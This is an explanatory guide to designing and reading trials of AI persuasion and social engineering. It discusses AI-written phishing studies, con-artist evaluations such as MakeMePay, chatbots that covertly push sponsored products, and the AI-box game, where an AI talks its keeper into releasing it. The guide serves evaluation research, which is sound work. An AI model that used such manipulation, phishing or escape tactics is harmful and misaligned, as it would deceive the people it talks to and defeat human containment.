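# How to design and read trials of AI persuasion and social engineering

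## What these trials test and what makes a result valid

Trials of AI persuasion test whether an AI system can change what people believe, or get them to do something they otherwise would not. A research field has developed around them since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reviews the experiments with human participants and now covers work up to October 2025. It reports that systems built on large language models frequently matched human persuaders, and sometimes outdid them, in areas such as politics, marketing, public health and charitable giving. Some AI companies now run such trials before releasing a model, and are expected to under European rules. A badly designed trial can therefore do harm by raising a false alarm or by clearing a model that was not properly tested.

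Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works covertly, for example by deception. Social engineering is a security term for deceiving or pressuring someone into giving access, information or money.

### The parts of a trial

Every trial has a persuader, which is an AI system or a human, and a target, the person (or model standing in for a person) whom the persuader tries to influence. The persuader makes a request, asking the target to adopt a belief or take an action, through a channel such as a chat window, an email or a phone call. Either side may have a stake, meaning something it really gains or loses by the outcome. Every trial also has a measure, which turns what happened into a result.

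Google DeepMind's recent work on manipulation has all of these. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, a language model talked with recruited participants and tried to influence their behavior in a simulated investment scenario. The researchers recorded each participant's attitude before and after the conversation, then had the participant make a choice. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group talked to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, another talked to a model given a direction to push in but no instructions to manipulate, and the third had no AI.

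*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both the process of manipulation and its outcome. King calls these propensity, which is how often the model tries manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is whether it changes minds. A model could be high in one and low in the other.

A phishing test has the same parts. Suppose a bank hires a security firm to find out whether its staff would give a password to a stranger. The persuader is the firm's tester, or a language model that drafts the tester's messages. The target is an employee who does not know about the test, the channel is email, and the request is to log in on a page that the firm controls. The stake is a working password, and the firm measures the share of recipients who enter one. Clicks on the link are easier to count, but they are only a proxy. They tend to accompany the outcome that worries the bank,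 but an employee can click without entering a password. Noels and colleagues sort the persuasion literature by the same distinction, separating changed beliefs and actions from indirect indicators of persuasiveness.

Researchers can also replace the human target with a second language model. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist, and a simulated target holds $100. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran their own version 250 times per model in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. Each conversation had at most ten turns, and they scored each model by the average number of dollars it obtained. Because no real money is involved, researchers can test fraud at scale without defrauding anyone, but the target also has nothing to protect.

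Three practices bear on how to run a trial. The first is experiments with people and automated tests such as MakeMePay. The second is authorised social-engineering testing, in which a client agrees in writing whom the testers may approach and how. The third is the AI-box game, which predates ChatGPT by two decades. One player plays a confined AI and tries to talk the other into letting it out, and the players often agree to keep the transcript secret.

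### Four claims, and what one success can settle

People cite persuasion trials to support different kinds of claims. Some claim only that an AI can succeed, while others claim that it succeeds at a certain rate, such as in one conversation out of ten. Others claim that the AI does better than an alternative, such as a human professional, a leaflet or an older model. A company may also want to claim that a model is safe to release.

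A single success is enough to show that persuasion can work. For example, one careful person handing over a password refutes the claim that no careful person ever would, and a larger sample or a control group would add little. But the success must meet criteria set before the trial, and the persuader must have caused it. If the target was going to comply anyway, the result is not evidence that persuasion worked.

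The same success gives almost no information about the success rate. A single attempt succeeds with probability equal to the true rate, so one success in one attempt gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%. Even that lower bound assumes the persuader made only one attempt. If the persuader made an unknown number of attempts and reported only the one that worked, a reader cannot distinguish a rate of one in four from one in four thousand.

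It also cannot support a comparison, because nobody knows what the same target would have done with a different persuader. The choice of comparison matters too. Noels and colleagues cite an estimate by Chen and co-authors that chatbots persuade voters about as well as human video advertisements do per person reached. But getting voters to talk to a chatbot is expensive, which for now limits its reach compared with broadcast media, so chatbots may still persuade fewer voters per dollar.

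Safety is the hardest claim to support because it covers users, targets and requests that no trial included. A successful attempt in a trial is evidence against it, but a run of failures supports it only weakly. If *n* attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. With no successes in 250 attempts, the number in the MakeMePay runs, the limit would be about 1.2%, so the model could still succeed up to about 12,000 times in a million later conversations. This estimate applies only if those conversations resemble the ones in the test.

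### Four kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which a trial's evidence supports a claim based on it. Methodologists usually distinguish four kinds, and persuasion research includes a failure or near miss for each.

A trial has internal validity if the persuader, rather than something else in the set-up, caused the change it measured. In three of the nine published automated tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, the model under test had originally played the target as well, so a high score could mean either that the model was persuasive or that it was easy to persuade. To fix this, they gave every model the same simulated target.

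A result has external validity if it carries over to other people, topics, channels and stakes. King reports that success in one domain did not predict success in another and that the model was least effective on health. A team that had tested only investment decisions would therefore have misjudged how effective the model was on health. King also notes that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

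A trial lacks construct validity if it measures something other than what it claims to measure. Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on MakeMeSay, a game in which the persuader must get a simulated target to say a codeword without noticing, because it refused every round. That zero could be mistaken for inability. High scores can mislead too. On one test of opinion change, the ranking of fifteen models correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on general knowledge and instruction-following (1 would be the identical order), more closely than with their ranking on any other persuasion test, so scores on it may partly reflect general competence. Across all nine persuasion tests, the rankings agreed only weakly, so the tests probably don't all measure the same ability.

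Statistical-conclusion validity is the extent to which the data support an inference, given how much of the pattern chance could produce. When Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated part of a test in which models argue for a wrong answer in a debate, the two rankings of the models correlated at only 0.43, so a ranking based on one run would have contained a good deal of noise. The team also tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests by features that might explain why their results disagree. The best grouping, by what the target gives up by yielding, had a p-value of 0.021 on its own and 0.23 after correction for the other seventeen tries. The team presented the pattern as exploratory, but if they had reported only the best grouping, it could have been mistaken for a discovery.

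How much each kind of validity matters depends on the claim. To show that an effect is possible, a trial must establish that the AI caused it, and its measure must capture the intended outcome, but it needs hardly any statistics. A comparison depends mainly on internal validity. A release decision requires all four kinds, and external validity is usually the weakest because ethics and cost keep researchers from testing the situations that worry them most.

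Part of this scheme has entered European regulation. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) makes internal validity, external validity and reproducibility the three marks of a rigorous evaluation. Its glossary puts sample size and statistical power under internal validity but has no entry for construct validity. That looks like a gap for persuasion, because a provider could run a large, well-controlled and repeatable test that mainly measured how often its model refuses.

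### Who relies on the results

The Code is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its drafters assumed that only some 5 to 15 providers would fall under the safety chapter. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those who sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". King instead defines it as the exploitation of emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. A study of ordinary volunteers may fit King's definition well and tell the EU something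 about large populations, but it can tell the EU very little about high-stakes decision-makers such as finance ministers.

Providers must complete the assessment before they put a model on the market. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess again. Under the Code, evaluators should try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the misusers they have in mind would, and should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and providers must normally bring in independent outside evaluators as well. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting at which the European Commission's AI Office discussed complementing these pre-release tests with information on how people actually use the models.

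In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published version 3.0 of its safety framework. Its new threshold, as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. King calls the threshold exploratory. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk. Under this version, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and release if the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the framework's capability thresholds. A low score can therefore help clear a model for release. If a model does reach the manipulation threshold, Google can still release it once safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough. One consideration in that decision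 is what other publicly available models can already do, so the safety claim can depend partly on a comparison with those models.

OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs how it handles severe risks. Persuasion was one of the framework's risk categories when OpenAI published MakeMePay in 2024, but it is not among the three areas of capability tracked in version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

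The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society as a whole, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the capability. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he also pointed out that comparable frameworks at other labs had no persuasion category. At the time, this was true of both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's framework. Anthropic had still studied persuasion as research. Noels and colleagues cite its 2024 finding that Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments on policy issues that were about as persuasive as those written by people.

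OpenAI's position may change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework in response to a model's hacking ability, rather than anything to do with persuasion. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework in force.

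## Fixing the claim and the winning condition

A researcher can't test the claim that an AI "can manipulate people" without specifying which people, what the AI would get them to do, and what counts as success. The disagreement behind the claim can supply these details. If two people expect different things to happen in a situation that a researcher could set up, that situation is the trial, and the event they disagree about is the winning condition. If they expect the same thing to happen, the trial can't settle their disagreement.

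Before the trial, it helps to have each side imagine losing and list the excuses it would make. A sceptic would say that the target wasn't paying attention or that a colleague would have stepped in, while a believer would say that the AI needed more time. The written rules should address each excuse. At a minimum, they should cover what counts as success, how long the target must engage, when a conversation ends, when the whole trial stops, which people or attempts to leave out, how to analyse the results, and who settles disputes.

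The AI-box game grew out of a dispute like this. One side proposed keeping an advanced AI on sealed hardware, with a text channel to its programmers as the only way out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, answered that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human ability, would talk its keepers into releasing it. The sceptic replied that he could always say no. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat, with the sceptic as "gatekeeper", and played two such games in 2002. The players had agreed on little more than secrecy and a two-hour minimum, and Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol only after the second game. He said he had voluntarily kept to the AI player's rules both times, and wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

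### What each AI-box rule protects

The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to let the AI out. Typing "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count. The AI also doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, although Yudkowsky conceded that a real AI could obviously use one to escape. These rules keep the game focused on the disputed question of whether words alone can change the gatekeeper's mind. They also make it a poor test of containment, because an AI that lost might have had several other ways out. For anyone who cares mainly about containment, Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a Trojan-horse gift does count and a third party reads the chat to decide whether the gatekeeper accepted one.

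In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player says that a typed phrase ends the game, but that a tricked release doesn't count. It is easy to see whether the phrase was typed, but not whether the decision was voluntary. Any winning condition that combines an event with a requirement about how it came about invites arguments over the requirement.

The gatekeeper must also talk to the AI for a minimum time, and Yudkowsky recommended at least two hours. The gatekeeper may not listen to classical music instead, or threaten to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it argues for its freedom. Asking for a week to think doesn't help, because the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper has to listen because the sceptic had claimed that he could hear anything an AI might say and still refuse. But a real guard could walk away or sleep on the decision,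 so a release under these rules doesn't show that an AI could persuade such a guard. A refusal after two hours is equally weak evidence that someone who guards the machine every day for a year would refuse.

The game lasts at least two hours and can continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking. During the game, the gatekeeper may argue illogically or drop out of character. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, complained that a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse Facebook while playing. His own rules ban both. These bans seem closer to the original dispute, since nobody can persuade a person who isn't reading, but they are hard to enforce over text chat.

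The game has one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to release the AI and can't consult friends. Release therefore depends on one person's decision, which is what the sceptic had in mind when saying "I can always just say no". A real laboratory that requires two signatures may be harder to talk round than a single gatekeeper, while one with lax security might lose its AI to what Yudkowsky called a night janitor with a cellphone. The game can't show how likely either outcome is.

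The oddest rule lets the AI player supply the result of every test, including any inspection of the AI's source code. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players must treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper can't then report that it killed the patients, but can still refuse to let the AI out. The rule makes up for abilities that a human player lacks, because Yudkowsky assumed that a transhuman AI could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. But it also removes a real gatekeeper's best defence, which is to check, so a win under this rule can't show that an AI would survive an honest inspection.

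If the players disagree about the protocol, the gatekeeper has the final say. This makes a release more convincing, because the person with most reason to deny it has accepted it, but a refusal less convincing, because the gatekeeper could have decided a close call in their own favour. The AI player may also argue about how to read the rules, so the judge is someone the AI player is trying to persuade. A research team would do better with an outside judge, or with a winning condition that requires no judgement.

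Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", though he sometimes used the word "experiment". The first description seems right, because his rules define a win but don't fix how many games to play or which of them count. The players also keep the conversation secret, so outsiders can't check that they followed the rules. An anecdote is still some evidence against a claim as strong as "no AI could ever persuade me", because if a human player can get out, a more capable AI presumably could too. A gatekeeper's win is much weaker evidence for that claim, since the gatekeeper resisted only a human playing the AI.

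### The ladder of outcomes

A phishing email has no single phrase that ends the game. The recipient may open it, click the link, type a password into the page behind the link, and perhaps go on to approve a payment. Each step is closer to the harm, and fewer people reach it. Suppose a firm sends 200 employees an AI-written message about an unpaid invoice, with these invented results:

| Rung | People | Share of all 200 (95% interval) | Share of those on the rung below |
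|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the message | 120 | 60% (53–67%) | – |
| Clicked the link | 44 | 22% (17–28%) | 37% |
| Entered a password | 18 | 9% (6–14%) | 41% |
| Approved a payment | 3 | 1.5% (0.5–4.3%) | 17% |

The firm could truthfully report a success rate of 60% or of 1.5%. It could also report that 41% of those who clicked gave away a password, an alarming figure based on only 44 people. So the winning condition has to specify the group the rate is calculated from as well as the step that counts as success. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), 741 students clicked on a simulated phishing email. They made up 55% of the 1,350 students on the mailing list and 59% of those who opened the message. Among students who answered the survey, about 70% had clicked.

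The result of comparing two persuaders can also depend on the outcome used to judge them. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, tested emails by GPT-4 and by a communications professional on about 9,000 employees of a US university. Overall, 50% of recipients opened the email, 12% clicked and 5% entered data. In a fake job offer, the human-written version led on opens (55% against 47%) and data entered (1.2% against 0.9%), while the AI version led on clicks (4.8% against 4.5%). Only the difference in opens was larger than chance would readily explain, so the human-written version would have won a trial judged on opens, but a trial judged on data entered would have had no winner.

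Many phishing studies measure only whether people click a link. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) reported click rates of 54% for both AI-written and expert-written emails, against 12% for a control group. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), they called the share of people who clicked the link the "success rate". Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) use the same term for clicks in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They emailed about 7,700 people and found that 10.0% clicked on messages that an AI had personalised, against 3.9% for generic ones. However, they state that an attacker may ultimately want passwords or a way to install malware, and that they measured only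 the first step.

Readers can't fill in the missing step with a standard conversion rate. In the university data, about half of those who clicked on a message from a supposed supervisor went on to enter data, compared with less than a quarter of those who clicked on the fake job offer.

Researchers have an understandable reason to prefer the lower rungs, which need smaller samples. Suppose the firm in the invented example wants to know whether a new model doubles the old one's success rate. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling), it needs about 70 people per group if it counts clicks, which would rise from 22% to 44%, and about 1,500 per group if it counts payments, which would rise from 1.5% to 3%. A sensible compromise is to name the highest rung the sample can support as the main outcome and to report all the others.

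The most serious outcome may also be one that nobody should let a target reach. Security testers have long had this problem. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a guide compiled by experienced penetration testers, advises them to prove that they could have reached sensitive data without viewing or downloading it, for example with a screenshot of file permissions. In Bethany and colleagues' study, the university's system recorded that a person had entered data but did not store what they typed. A firm could likewise count a click on "approve" as a payment and move no money, provided it had written down that click as the winning condition.

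### From attitudes to actions

Trials of opinion and behaviour also have a ladder of outcomes, which runs from a stated attitude, such as a rating of a policy from 0 to 100, to an intention and then to an action. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of AI-written phishing emails, measured attitudes and intentions but not actions. Its participants judged workplace messages and said what they would do on receiving them. The paper contrasts this with the clicks that Czybik and colleagues recorded, and treats laboratory ratings and field behaviour as separate measures.

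The best evidence on whether one rung can substitute for another comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI models talk to UK adults about real petitions, in two studies with 14,779 people in total. Afterwards, participants could say they wished to sign, and those who did could go to a separate website to do so. The researchers counted a signature only when someone had entered their name and email address there, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

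The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who had.

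These correlations are imprecise. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with values from about −0.48 to 0.55, so attitudes and actions may still be related, but the study shows that we shouldn't assume they move together. A trial meant to support a claim about fraud or donations should therefore measure an action, while attitudes may be the right outcome for a claim about public opinion.

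Even when a trial measures an action, its designers may have to choose how to score it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let people give any part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the fundraisers did. Among those who gave, it raised the average gift by 13 pence more. The team had named the proportion of the bonus donated, which combines the two, as the primary outcome.

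### Preregistration and changes of plan

Preregistration means publishing a dated record of the design and planned analysis before collecting data. Yudkowsky's protocol contains a rudimentary form of it. He suggested that the players announce on a public forum that they had agreed to play, and for what payment. Hal Finney, a reader, also wanted them to let other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firmly he meant to refuse.

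Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments. Set beside the AI-box protocol, their attitude studies show how much a modern trial specifies:

| | Yudkowsky's protocol | Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude studies |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Gatekeeper knowingly releases the AI | Average of three 0–100 ratings shifts more than after a neutral chat |
| Minimum engagement | A time that the players agree beforehand | Two turns |
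| End of conversation | Open, if the gatekeeper keeps talking | Ten turns, or four minutes of inactivity |
| End of trial | No rule | About 1,000 completed conversations per human group |
| Exclusions | Tricked releases don't count | People who leave before the conversation or fail an engagement check |
| Analysis | None | A statistical model that the team specified in advance |
| Disputes | Gatekeeper decides | Numerical ratings leave little to dispute |

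The rule for ending a trial affects its chance of a false alarm. Suppose an AI has no effect, and a team tests for one after each fifth of its planned sample, stopping as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. Its chance of a false alarm is then about 14%. The team can avoid this by testing once, at a sample size fixed in advance, or by correcting for the extra tests. The first petition study had a target of 8,000 people. The researchers randomised 8,412, lost 339 who didn't finish, removed 73 who failed an attention check, and analysed the remaining 8,000. Because they reported each of these numbers, a reader can compare the result with the plan.

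Fixing the analysis also stops a team from picking whichever statistical test favors its claim. Bethany and colleagues marked the AI's overall lead in clicks (12.2% against 10.9%) as statistically significant, with a t-value of 1.84. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test, which checks only for a lead by the AI, would give about 0.03 before any correction for multiple comparisons. Either test can be defensible, but only if the team chose it before seeing which way the difference went.

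Researchers can still run unplanned analyses. In the first petition study, the comparison of attitudes with signatures was exploratory. After finding no correlation, the researchers preregistered the same question for the second study and tested it on new participants. A precise plan can still specify an outcome that doesn't match the claim, so a reader should compare the two before checking whether the team followed the plan.

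Changing the plan is acceptable if the team reports what it had planned, what it did instead, why, and whether it had already seen the results. Where possible, it should also report the result under the original plan. During the 15-month experiment on employees described in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), the company cancelled one of the last three simulated attacks, a fake message from the chief executive, because it was confusing staff. The paper discloses this in a footnote. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list their deviations in an appendix. They also resurveyed their participants months later to see whether the effects had lasted, and state that they had not preregistered that follow-up.

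## Setting the stakes

How hard a winning condition is to reach depends on what each side stands to gain or lose. A gatekeeper who loses $10 by releasing the AI has a reason to refuse, but a volunteer loses nothing by moving a survey slider from 40 to 60.

A trial overstates how persuasive the persuader is if the target has too little reason to resist. People may agree out of politeness or curiosity, or to end the conversation sooner. If a human persuader has too little reason to succeed, the trial understates what people can do and makes an AI look better by comparison than it should. For this reason, researchers who compare AI with experts often pay the experts bonuses. An AI isn't paid, so the nearest equivalent is the effort evaluators put into its instructions and set-up.

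The target's stake can also be too high. If every target refuses no matter what the persuader does, a good persuader and a bad one both score zero. Such a trial can't rank persuaders, though it may still be evidence that people with that much to lose are hard to persuade.

### The AI-box payments

In the two games of 2002, the AI player agreed to pay the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper did not release the AI. The sum was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Yudkowsky called this payment the AI player's "handicap", and it gave both players something to lose.

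His protocol forbids any other real-world inducement. The AI player can promise the gatekeeper anything inside the story, but can't offer to pay $100 after the game, get someone else to make that offer, or hire thugs to make threats. Without this rule, a release might show only that the gatekeeper preferred $100 to $10.

The protocol also suggests a harsher variant, an even bet, in which a gatekeeper who releases the AI has to pay instead of just missing out on the prize. With $10 on each side, the difference between holding out and giving in rises from $10 to $20. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI player needed a larger handicap.

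He won both games, but stakes of $10 or $20 may not have given anyone much reason to refuse. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into a release. He played three more games on those terms, winning the first and losing the next two.

The gatekeeper who lost the first of those games later argued that his defeat showed little. He had intended to be indifferent to the money and wanted to see how the AI player would try to win. He thought the AI player couldn't beat anyone with a real motive outside the game to hold out, whether money or reputation. If he is right, a release by an indifferent gatekeeper doesn't test the sceptic's claim, which was about someone determined to refuse.

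Raising the sum doesn't simply fix this, because it attracts different players. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded to release it. The people who offered thousands of dollars seemed to him curious rather than convinced that they couldn't be persuaded, and he checked that they could afford to lose the money. Someone rich enough may care as little about losing $5,000 as another player does about losing $10.

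A large bet also changes what the game tests. A player who becomes convinced, within the story, that releasing the AI is best for the world may still refuse because they have thousands of dollars at risk. Real guards would have a great deal to lose from a wrong release, but they might also gain something from a right one, such as a new medicine, and a bet on refusal reproduces only the potential loss.

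Five games are too few to show whether the stakes affected the results. If the stakes made no difference, the two losses would still both fall in the three high-stakes games 30% of the time. The opponents and the order of play also changed with the money at stake. A proper test would use one kind of player and assign the stakes at random.

### Stated and real payments

Economists face a similar problem when they value things that aren't sold, such as cleaner rivers. They ask people how they would vote on a policy that would cost their household a certain sum each year, but nobody collects the money. People usually say they would pay more than they do when the bill is real, and the gap between the two amounts is known as hypothetical bias.

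*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) describes the concepts that economists developed for judging such answers. Criterion validity is how closely answers match a measure nearer the truth, such as real payments. Incentive compatibility is whether the question format rewards a truthful answer. Consequentiality is whether respondents believe the survey matters.

Suppose a researcher offers someone a book or $1 and hands over whichever they pick. The person gains nothing by misreporting their preference, so the format is incentive compatible. If the researcher instead asks for the lowest sum the person would accept instead of the book, and pays that sum, the person can gain by exaggerating. The usual remedy is to draw an amount at random after the person has answered. If the amount is at least the sum they named, they get that amount in cash, and otherwise they get the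 book. Their answer then determines whether they get cash or the book, but not how much cash, so their best answer is what the book is worth to them.

Monetary stakes don't work if participants think the researcher won't pay. But a choice can have real consequences without money. For example, signing a real petition publicly commits the signer, and the signature reaches a real campaign.

A control group removes only part of the hypothetical bias. Suppose people say they would give 30p of a £1 bonus after a neutral chat and 50p after talking to an AI. If both groups would really give 10p less than they say, the 20p difference is still correct. But if both would really give 60% of what they say, they would give 18p and 30p, and the true effect is 12p. If the AI mainly taught people what a generous person is supposed to say, the true effect could be zero.

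A team that can afford only a few real payments can randomly give some people in each group a real choice and others a hypothetical one, then check whether the AI's effect is the same in both. Adjusting hypothetical results by a standard discount from another study is riskier, because the gap between hypothetical and real choices depends on what is on offer and how the researchers ask.

With a simulated target, there is no real payment to compare with. Alexander and Kling gave six language models a published survey about water quality and asked them to advise a household. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, voted for the policy every time when the household's income was $75,000, even at a cost of $3,000 a year. In a separate round, they asked it for the most a household with an income of $100,000 should pay, and its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The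 two newest models were more coherent, but their valuations averaged about four and six times those of people in the original survey. So the play money that a simulated target hands over in MakeMePay is a poor guide to what a person would give up.

### What a £1 donation can show

In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about ten minutes, and each participant could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

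The analysis covered 2,888 people, with 1,528 in the AI group, 1,019 in the canvasser group and 341 in the control group. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average share of the bonus that people gave by 21.3 percentage points (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 (1.5 to 11.6). The bonus was £1, so one point is one penny per person.

The paper's abstract describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the difference between the two effects, which was 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). If the difference is held at 14.7 pence and the canvassers' effect varies across its interval, the ratio ranges from about 2.3 to 11.

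About four and a half months later, the researchers invited the participants back and gave them a new £1 bonus. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The AI's lead was 1.4 points (interval −2.2 to 5.0). Even the top of that interval is far below the original 14.7, so the lead had probably shrunk, at least among people who returned. This would matter to a charity looking for regular donors, but less to a fraudster, who may need only one payment.

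The £1 stake is enough to show that the AI changed what people did, not just what they said, because participants gave up money they could have kept. The canvassers faced the same test, so the result is good evidence that an AI can outperform professional fundraisers, in text, at getting small donations for a well-known charity.

The experiment provides much less evidence about larger sums, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call the behaviour "consequential but low-stakes". At the study's pay rate of about £12 an hour, £1 is five minutes' work, and the researchers had supplied the money. The canvassers' firm had previously raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36.50 each. Because of the cap, the experiment also can't distinguish a persuader who could have obtained £2 from one who could have obtained £50.

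Most people also don't need to guard against giving to Save the Children. A fraud victim loses money and gets nothing they wanted, while a donor may be glad to have given. Raising the bonus to £100 would bring the experiment closer to a large donation, but it still wouldn't test fraud.

### Petitions, effort and books

The first petition study by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured several actions with different costs in the same 8,000 people. Each petition had a sponsoring organisation, and participants could also support it with money or effort:

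| Action | Cost to the target | Effect compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a donation with the sponsor instead of moving it to another charity | Nothing further | +11.3 percentage points |
| Sign the petition | Name, email address and future emails | +12.8 percentage points |
| Give part of the study bonus | Up to £4 | +4.9 points of the bonus, or about 8p |
| Click up to 100 times, earning the sponsor 3p a click | Repetitive effort | +2.3 clicks, or about 7p |

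The units differ, but the effects on money and effort look modest compared with those on signing. The result for clicks was also no longer statistically significant without the petition about child poverty. The money and effort required may not fully explain the difference, because the researchers had instructed the AI to get a signature. In the Save the Children experiment, where the AI asked for a donation directly, the effect on giving was about four times as large.

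The researchers also randomised the size of the bonus, to £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. Among people with a £2 or £4 bonus, the AI raised the average gift by about 12p. If those two groups were equally large, that is about 4% of the average bonus, close to the overall figure of 4.9 points. The AI's effect as a share of the bonus therefore changed little within this range, but it could be very different at £40.

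Targets give up nothing by giving a rating, which may partly explain why effects on attitudes did not track effects on signing. In the first study, conditions in which people reported learning more tended to have larger effects on support for the petition (a correlation of 0.87), but not on signing (−0.15). In the second, the effects of the eight persuasion strategies ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations on support, but only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points on signing. A trial that used ratings alone would have made the choice of strategy look far more important than it was for getting signatures.

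Shopping offers another way to attach a cost to a choice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 US readers of e-books to pick one to receive after the study. Their software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others. They compared a search page with four versions of a chatbot, which ran on five different models:

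| Version | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promotes them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot that promotes them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promotes them and hides its intent | 40.7% |

Chance alone would give about 20%. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to the promoting chatbot's success.

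People have little to lose when picking one free book over another, so the researchers added a second choice between the book and $1 in cash. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction, because the people it persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else.

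That conclusion seems stronger than the data support. With about 400 people per group, the margin of error on a comparison of two groups is nearly 7 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Most people in every group also preferred $1 to the book they had just picked, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Suppose 35% of those who picked a sponsored book kept it instead of taking the $1, which is roughly the overall rate. Then about 21% of people who used the promoting chatbot would have picked and kept a sponsored book, compared with 8% of those who used the search page. The chatbot's lead would still be large, but it would be 14 points instead of 39.

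Salvi and colleagues chose to offer $1 after a pilot in which nearly everyone took $2 instead of the book, which would have hidden any difference between the groups. At $1, about 35% kept the book, so the figure could move in either direction. This was a sensible way to make the test sensitive, but the 35% reflects the amount the researchers picked as well as how much people wanted the books.

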